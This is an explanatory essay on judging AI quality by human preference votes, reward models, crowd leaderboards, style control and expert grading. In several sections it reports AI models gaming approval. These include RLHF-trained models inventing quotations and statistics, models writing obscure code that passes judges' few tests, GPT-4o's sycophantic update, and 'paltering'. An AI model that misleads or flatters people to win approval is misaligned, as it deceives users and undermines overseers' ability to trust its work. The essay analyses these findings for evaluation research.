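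A chi-square of 4.1 corresponds to a probability of about 4%, but Noll reported less than 0.1%. He also ran nine of these tests, and nine independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. His data are therefore weak evidence that the technical staff were less misled than the typists and secretaries, though he may have been right.

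## Use blind preference to measure quality

Organisers who want to know whether a machine's work is good can hold a blind preference vote instead of asking judges to identify its maker. AI companies use such votes to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This training also rewards answers that benefit from mistakes the judges tend to make.

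### When the judge's choice is the right measure

Preference works best when the aim is to please or help the person judging. If someone asks for a funny birthday message and picks one of two, their choice is very close to what the test is meant to measure. A comedy expert could hardly overrule that choice, because the person who made it knows the friend who will read the message.

People's choices also track correctness to some extent when they can follow the reasoning. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied votes on 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and on 80 questions from a smaller collection. They scored the answers on 12 attributes, mainly using AI graders, and measured how well each attribute predicted the votes. Correctness, completeness and plausibility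 were among the best predictors. But they defined plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right "regardless of truth", so voters seem to have rewarded convincing explanations as well as correct ones.

Some votes may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is worded. They think this is common for judgments about values. When they removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. People probably have a real preference when choosing a message for a friend, but may not when they are paid to compare 50 pairs of messages for strangers. Organisers can check for this by showing each judge a few pairs twice, with the order reversed the second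 time.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's manner

In 2023 many developers believed they could match ChatGPT cheaply by training a freely available model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained several models, including Meta's LLaMA, on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. For 255 new prompts, 71 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

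Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B before imitation | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B trained on ChatGPT's general conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B trained on factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

General imitation made the model worse at recalling facts and did not improve its coding or its score on a broad academic test. Training on factual questions did help, so a model could learn a narrow task through imitation, but the crowd workers judged the models trained on general imitation.

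Those models had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitation. In one example, the imitation compared two machine-learning methods in an introduction, four bullet points and a summary, and Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate.

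The crowd workers had noticed a real improvement. The imitations followed instructions far better than the original LLaMA, which often failed to do what the prompt asked. The ratings were good evidence of this improvement, but not good evidence that the imitations matched ChatGPT. More training data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger underlying model improved both the ratings and the test scores.

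The choice of prompts may also have helped the imitations. Gudibande and colleagues removed prompts about coding because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but it excluded a subject where a qualified judge could have run the code to see which answer worked.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The imitation models had copied another model's style. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval could itself produce convincing errors. They used programming problems and questions about a long story, both with known answers.

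For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had three minutes to read a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and could check the story. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct decisions.

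They trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
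|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. Approval is weaker evidence of correctness when judges approve more wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and judges approve 80% of the right ones. If they also approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being right. If they approve 70.2% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before judging.

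Judges' comments show how wrong answers persuaded them. The story models invented statistics and quotations, or chose real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so judges relied on the few tests they wrote, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

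#### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the code behind these results and reported two serious flaws in the story task. The training software cut the stories so short that it left 86% to 88% of examples without enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the story. The story models therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

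Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full story and using a newer LLaMA that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or its reasoning must account for some of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or the other story version, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problems.

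Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a discussion of the same critique. They said developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long documents. The reply reasonably describes some training, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

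The experiment is still good evidence about the judges, who approved most of the wrong answers even though they did have access to the story, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces a misleading model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their repeat of the experiment suggests that a model may instead improve its score by answering correctly, if it has enough information and the reward model can recognise a correct answer.

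*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both approval and misleading language. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how preference data contributed to this behavior.

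One of several changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the company tested the new version on a small number of users, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

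The customers gave the ratings themselves, so this should have been close to the best case for using preference to measure quality. But someone upset about a quarrel may like an answer that takes their side and be worse off for following it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user's opinion a month later might have been a better measure. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for flattery and said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good.

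#### How a small bias grows

Training can turn a slight bias in the votes into a strong tendency in the model. In a mathematical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) finds that training makes a model agree with users' beliefs more often if the reward model gives higher average scores to answers that agree.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, voters choose the one that agrees with the user's mistaken belief 55% of the time. In the usual model of such votes, agreement is then worth a bonus of ln(55/45), or 0.2, in the reward. Training changes the odds of an agreeing answer to

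new odds = old odds × e<sup>0.2*β*</sup>,

where *β* measures how strongly the training pursues reward rather than keeping the model close to its original behaviour. If the model first agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, it will do so 40% of the time when *β* is 5, 65% when it is 10 and 93% when it is 20. Each voter was only slightly biased, but the finished model flatters most users at the higher settings.

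Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with the user, just large enough to stop the habit from growing. In this example the penalty would be 0.2. To set it, developers need to know which answers merely agree with the user and which agree because the user is right.

### Judges who cannot check the substance

The crowd workers comparing ChatGPT with its imitations, and the people with three minutes to check a long story, had a similar problem. They could not easily verify the answer, so they had to rely on what they could see, such as whether it was fluent, confident and long enough to look thorough. (Voters on public leaderboards also respond to formatting.)

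These clues are often useful. Before training, Wen's story model frequently contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. In one case it argued for choice A at the start and B at the end, and judges were right to distrust it. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so consistency was no longer a reliable sign of a right answer. A clue that works on ordinary writing can stop working once developers train a model to win approval.

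Suppose a correct but plain answer competes with a wrong but polished one. A share *c* of judges check the facts and choose the correct answer. The rest go by appearance and choose the polished answer 70% of the time. The correct answer's share of the vote is

*c* + 0.3 × (1 − *c*).

If 10% of judges check, the correct answer gets 37% of the votes. It wins only if more than about 29% of them check.

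An experiment on medical diagnosis suggests that physicians resist fluent mistakes better than lay people do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that AI explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. If the lay people's figures are percentage points, the explanations improve their accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34).

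The participants were making diagnoses, not voting for the better answer. But a lay person who is persuaded to follow a wrong explanation would probably vote for it too.

Organisers can measure this weakness before relying on the votes by including some well-written answers they know to be wrong and counting how often judges approve them. If judges approve wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, the organisers can report that people liked the machine's answers, but not that the answers were good.

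### Ask for criteria and reasons

A simple improvement is to replace the single vote with separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Li and colleagues calculated a ranking for each of their 12 attributes. These rankings mostly agreed with the overall one. But in one of the two collections, GPT-3.5 did better than the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic and self-consistency, which a single vote would have hidden.

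Criteria and overall preference can also lead to quite different assessments of current models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its November 2026 model, gives two scores for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work. One is the percentage earned on a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and the other is an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | Rubric score | Elo rating |
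|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 meet almost the same share of the requirements, but Opus leads by 189 Elo points, so it should win about 75% of comparisons between them. Opus may have strengths that the rubric omits, or its work may merely look better. Collecting written reasons for the preferences can help organisers find out which.

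Rubrics also have gaps. The Remote Labor Index, a test described below, found that work could meet every item on a detailed list and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Including accuracy in a rubric also doesn't help judges tell whether an answer is correct. Those who can't tell may score accuracy by how plausible the answer sounds.

### Have experts compare finished work

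*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses judges who know the work and give written reasons. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or presentation. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

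For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, without labels, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, long enough to open the files and check the calculations. Wen's judges had three to ten minutes, and a voter on a website may spend only one minute.

The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reported this as the share of tasks on which the AI did better than an expert, but the figure includes ties. Counting ties also raises parity above 50%. Two equally good workers would each win half of the comparisons that were not tied, so each would score 50% plus half the share of ties. If 10% of comparisons were ties, parity would be 55%.

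The experts' reasons are more informative than the score. Claude was strongest on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Prompting it to check its work and inspect the layout removed the squares, and its win rate rose by five points. Some of that gain came from presentation, but a client could reasonably reject a report covered in black squares.

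Even in blind comparisons, experts disagree and may recognise the machine. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, so judges could have noticed OpenAI's frequent dashes, Claude's use of the first person, or Grok's occasional references to itself by name.

#### Later scores and model judges

Expert grading is expensive, so several later users of the tasks have changed the grading method. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's economic output and energy use, used a Gemini model to compare the AI's work with the expert's. That model and two other AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time.

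Agreement among AI judges may reflect shared tastes. GPT-4 rated the ChatGPT imitations about as highly as the crowd workers did. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds systematic differences between AI and human judges, and reviews earlier evidence that AI judges favour longer answers. It also offers a way to correct an AI judge's scores using a small number of human scores. The correction brings the AI judge's scores closer to human preferences, so it cannot remove mistakes that the humans also make.

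In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published results from GDPval-AA v2, its adaptation of GDPval. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it should win about 44% of comparisons between them. Yet Astra scored higher on benchmarks of business workflows (69% against 60%) and reasoning over professional documents. It also took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have put less work into the finished product. These ratings rank models against one another, so they do not update the 47.6% that human experts produced in 2025.

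### Ask whether a client would accept the work

Comparing two works shows which is better, but both may be unusable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard instead. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, along with the work a professional delivered for each. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

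Evaluators read the client's instructions and compare the AI's files with the professional's. A project passes if they judge that "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job and that it satisfies the instructions as well as the professional's work does. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators explain each decision in writing, and can fail a project for one serious fault even if the rest looks impressive.

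In October 2025, the best AI system passed 2.5% of freelance projects. In the same month, OpenAI published the GDPval score of 47.6%. Both results can be right because the projects and standards differed. GDPval tasks come with full instructions and consist mostly of office documents, while many of the freelance projects require video, 3D models or other design work and take much longer. Either figure alone would have misled readers about what AI could do at work.

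Since then the scores have risen steeply. Anthropic reports these results for November 2026:

| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

In 13 months the best result rose from about six projects to nearly a hundred. This is stronger evidence of capability than a lead in votes, because the projects are varied and long, and an AI cannot pass just by beating another weak system.

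The test's scores may be slightly too low, because the evaluators know which work is the professional's and people tend to mark work down when they believe a machine made it. The evaluators also have to imagine a client, and nobody pays for the AI's version. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

They also report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this was easy to achieve in 2025. Two people who each pass 2.5% of projects at random will agree about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again on a model like Fable 5.2 would be much more informative.

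### Use a proof that a computer can check

For some tasks, work can be checked without anyone forming an impression of it. In a machine-checked proof, someone states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a person or an AI writes the proof in the same language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The proof passes if every step is valid and fails otherwise, regardless of how elegant or confidently worded it is.

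Unlike testing, the same method can establish that a program is correct, because a proof can cover every possible input. The faulty programs in Wen's study passed the tests that judges wrote because those tests covered only a few inputs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. Checking the statement matters more as AI models take over the translation into formal language, a task that Anthropic says Fable 5.2 makes more efficient. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

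A proof also doesn't show whether a theorem has other qualities people may care about, such as whether it is interesting or whether the argument helps anyone understand it. And most work has no formal statement to prove. For example, no program can establish that a condolence letter is kind, so the person who receives it is a better judge.

Organisers can still use software to check some parts of a task. A program that searched Wen's stories for each quotation would have found the invented ones in seconds. In a financial report, software can check the sums and whether each figure matches its source, which gives the expert more time to judge the advice.

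## Read a crowd-rated leaderboard: ratings and style

Chatbot Arena, the best-known source of blind preference votes, began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for text conversations, using 9,241,799 votes.

On Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the models' names appear only after the vote, and that votes by people who already know the names don't affect the ranking. A model normally needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

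### How votes become ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each AI model a rating *R* and assumes that only the gap between two ratings affects the result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

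For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, the higher-rated model should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 20 points | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The formula has no place for ties, so analysts either drop them or count each one as half a win for both sides.

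A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70.4 points, so A is rated about 141 points above C. That gap predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena needs this indirect comparison because its 427 models form more than 90,000 pairs.

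The shortcut relies on the strong assumption that one number can describe each model. If C in fact usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

Only the gaps between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,527 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,095 on another. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place and 34 more than the model in 15th. By the formula, the leader should beat the 15th-placed model in only about 55% of votes.

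### How style control works

In 2024, people who followed the leaderboard wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang suspected that voters were responding to length and formatting. They introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from LMSYS, the research group behind the site. They adapted it from a method other researchers had used to correct for the effect of length on AI judges.

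The method adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/174 + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>3</sub>*z*<sub>3</sub> + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*z*<sub>4</sub>.

The number 174 is 400/ln 10, which converts rating points to natural logarithms. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headers, bold text or lists. Each *γ* is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The computer estimates the weights and ratings together from the votes.

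LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, (A − B)/(A + B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that *z* = 1 means one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's odds of winning are e<sup>0.249</sup>, or 1.28 to 1, which is a 56% chance.

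Two imaginary models, Terse and Wordy, each win half of their votes against the other, so their ordinary ratings are equal. If Wordy's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the formula attributes 0.249 × 174, or 43 points, of Wordy's strength to length. Terse is therefore 43 points ahead after style control.

On the real leaderboard, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. OpenAI's leading model stayed first. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later tried adding emoji and emotional tone to the list of features.

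Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RSI Arena*. In this view, a rating gap corresponds to the win rate in the table above only for answers that match in length and formatting, and the models' actual answers may not match.

### The French votes of 2026

The most detailed public test of style control uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 non-tied votes on French conversations. Their main analysis covers 116 models with at least 100 votes each. They measured only the text that was on the screen when each person voted.

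They estimated how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raised the odds of winning, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
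| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

A 19% rise in the odds turns an even contest into odds of 1.19 to 1, which is only a 54% chance of winning. An 11% rise gives a 53% chance.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with a lot of bold text is usually also long and divided into lists, so the estimate for bold text considered alone also reflects length and lists. The last column uses slightly fewer votes, 127,092, but that explains little of the drop. On those same votes, the figure for bold text still falls from 20.4% with formatting alone to 11.0% with everything included. Neither figure measures the effect of bolding words in a finished answer.

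Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words. It has almost no relation to an answer's length, and its link with winning held through several changes in how the researchers measured it. A wide vocabulary may just mean that an answer contains more specific information, so the researchers don't claim that voters enjoy rich language.

#### What happened to the ranking

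With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Ranks changed this much even though the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.93, because many models have nearly equal ratings and a modest change in points can move a model past dozens of others.

Compar:IA's live leaderboard lets visitors switch style control on and off. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted ranking would be more believable to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model, but that belief isn't independent evidence for the ranking. Some oddities remained, such as the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite staying 4th, well above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

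Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removes a bias and leaves differences in ability intact, the adjusted ranking should agree with the benchmarks more closely than the raw ranking does. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two lists put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
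|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

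Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven benchmarks. None of these drops is statistically significant, and seven results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because the benchmarks cover many of the same models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium also have no score on the broadest benchmark, so it can't show whether the largest moves were improvements. The comparison removes the usual reason for assuming that an adjusted ranking is closer to ability, but it doesn't establish that style control makes a ranking worse.

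### Bias or quality

Style control may remove some advantages worth keeping, as LMSYS acknowledged from the start. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step will be longer, but it may also be more useful and more likely to be right. Style control subtracts the advantage of length whether voters were fooled by padding or helped by an explanation.

In 2026 Arena also corrected its ratings for the position of the answers, which is easier to defend than correcting for length, because extra length can make an answer better and position can't. In March it began turning some ordinary chats into battles, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Arena added a term for position to the formula, just as it had for length.

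One reason to treat style as a bias is that models trained to imitate ChatGPT won over crowd workers with their manner, not their accuracy. In the French data, bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With all the features included, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary variety barely changed. We would expect this if bold text makes a good first impression that fades as people learn more about the two models. But people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or tastes.

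Other French results fit the idea that voters reward completeness and clarity. Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. Readers who want complete answers would vote this way, since a second paragraph is more likely than a tenth to add something essential. Code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks, so voters seem to have liked code blocks where they were useful. The code-block comparison is tentative because the researchers sorted the requests with simple keyword rules. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite an analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials.

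Stronger models also tend to format more. In the French data, a model's average formatting correlated with its raw rating at 0.60. Voters may have rated these models higher because of the formatting, or the companies with the best models may also have trained them to organise their answers well.

The benchmark comparison can't settle this either, because most of those benchmarks check whether a final answer is correct. If headings help a reader find the correct answer, that is a real advantage that the benchmarks don't measure.

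Researchers could separate the explanations by showing the same answers to some voters with formatting and to others without, then comparing the votes. They should also test understanding by asking readers a question about the content or asking them to find a planted error. If formatting wins votes and also helps readers understand, models should get credit for it. Otherwise, researchers are right to remove its effect with style control, at least when the aim is to find the most informative model.

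Even useful formatting can become a poor guide to quality once developers train for it, as consistency did when Wen's team trained a story model to win approval. Reward models can rely on style more than voters do. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on Arena votes selected because style and preference conflicted, and the models matched the voters' choices between 20% and 51% of the time.

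### RSI Arena: ten models and their voters

Huang and colleagues could compare votes, benchmarks and answer length across models with a common origin. In September and October 2026, ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, each spent up to six days training the same unfinished NVIDIA model into an assistant. Visitors to an AI conference and a website then voted on the resulting assistants without seeing names. NVIDIA's own finished version served as a reference.

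Huang and colleagues measured how much of the benchmark gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's version each agent had closed, taking the median over 12 tests. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, while the median length of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.78. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were almost equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

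We can't conclude from these figures that length predicts votes better than ability does. With only ten models, a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 could easily produce the observed 0.73, so the two figures are indistinguishable. Length and ability may also be correlated with each other. After style control, the correlations with progress and with length were both 0.72.

Individual benchmarks varied widely in how closely they matched the voters' ranking. WildBench, in which an AI judge rates chat answers, ordered the models almost exactly as the voters did (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation for AIME, a mathematics competition, was only 0.10, and the model with the best AIME score came eighth of ten with voters. Its agent had trained it to reason at length before answering, but the arena hid that reasoning, so voters sometimes saw only a short or forced answer.

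#### What the agents did with the votes

Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last, with a median answer of 61 tokens, roughly two or three sentences. The new version's median answer was 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating went from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below.

Style control had already adjusted for length, so a gain of 172 points suggests that the longer answers were also better in other ways, although a simple correction may fail for answers as short as 61 tokens. Models could also improve without writing longer answers. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of almost the same length as before, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra stayed near the top with much shorter answers.

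The votes helped most of the agents make models that people preferred, but the models' benchmark scores hardly changed. The small changes in those scores had no clear relation to the changes in human ratings.

The second round also shows that two models can be nearly level with style control even when voters prefer one of them. With style control, the Astra-trained model was seven points ahead of NVIDIA's, which predicts an almost even split. Without it, NVIDIA's model was 93 points ahead, which predicts that it will win 63% of votes. In 65 direct contests near the end, NVIDIA's model won 39, lost 18 and tied the rest, or 66% if a tie counts as half a win. That is much closer to the prediction without style control, though this isn't an independent test, because some of those votes also went into the ratings.

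The weights also changed from one set of votes to another.

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| RSI Arena, first round | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| RSI Arena, second round | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

Each RSI Arena round had about a thousand usable votes or fewer, so its weights are imprecise. Still, applying one leaderboard's weights to another is unjustified.

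### Social Arena: reduce the effect in advance

Style control corrects votes after people have cast them, but an organiser can also design the vote so that length matters less. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on social situations, such as a meeting between two former colleagues whose careers have gone in different directions. Each model wrote what one character would say or do next, with a short account of the character's thinking.

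The longer answer won only 51.05% of the comparisons, compared with 72% in RSI Arena. Wang and colleagues credit three features of the design:

- **Short replies.** The instructions asked for one to three sentences of dialogue, which left little room for padding and none for elaborate formatting.
- **Detailed criteria.** Trained judges rated how well each model understood the characters' emotions, intentions and beliefs, and separately whether the behaviour was appropriate.
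- **Written reasons.** Judges had to point to specific content in both answers. The guidelines prohibited vague praise such as "clearer" or "more thorough".

At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judges chose the second answer more often than the first (43.6% against 39.2%), so the design did not remove every bias.

The explanation for the low length effect is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues did not show the same replies to people who simply voted for the one they liked, so we can't tell whether the criteria, the reasons or the short format kept the effect low. The short format may be the main cause, and it would be useless for a legal analysis or a computer program.

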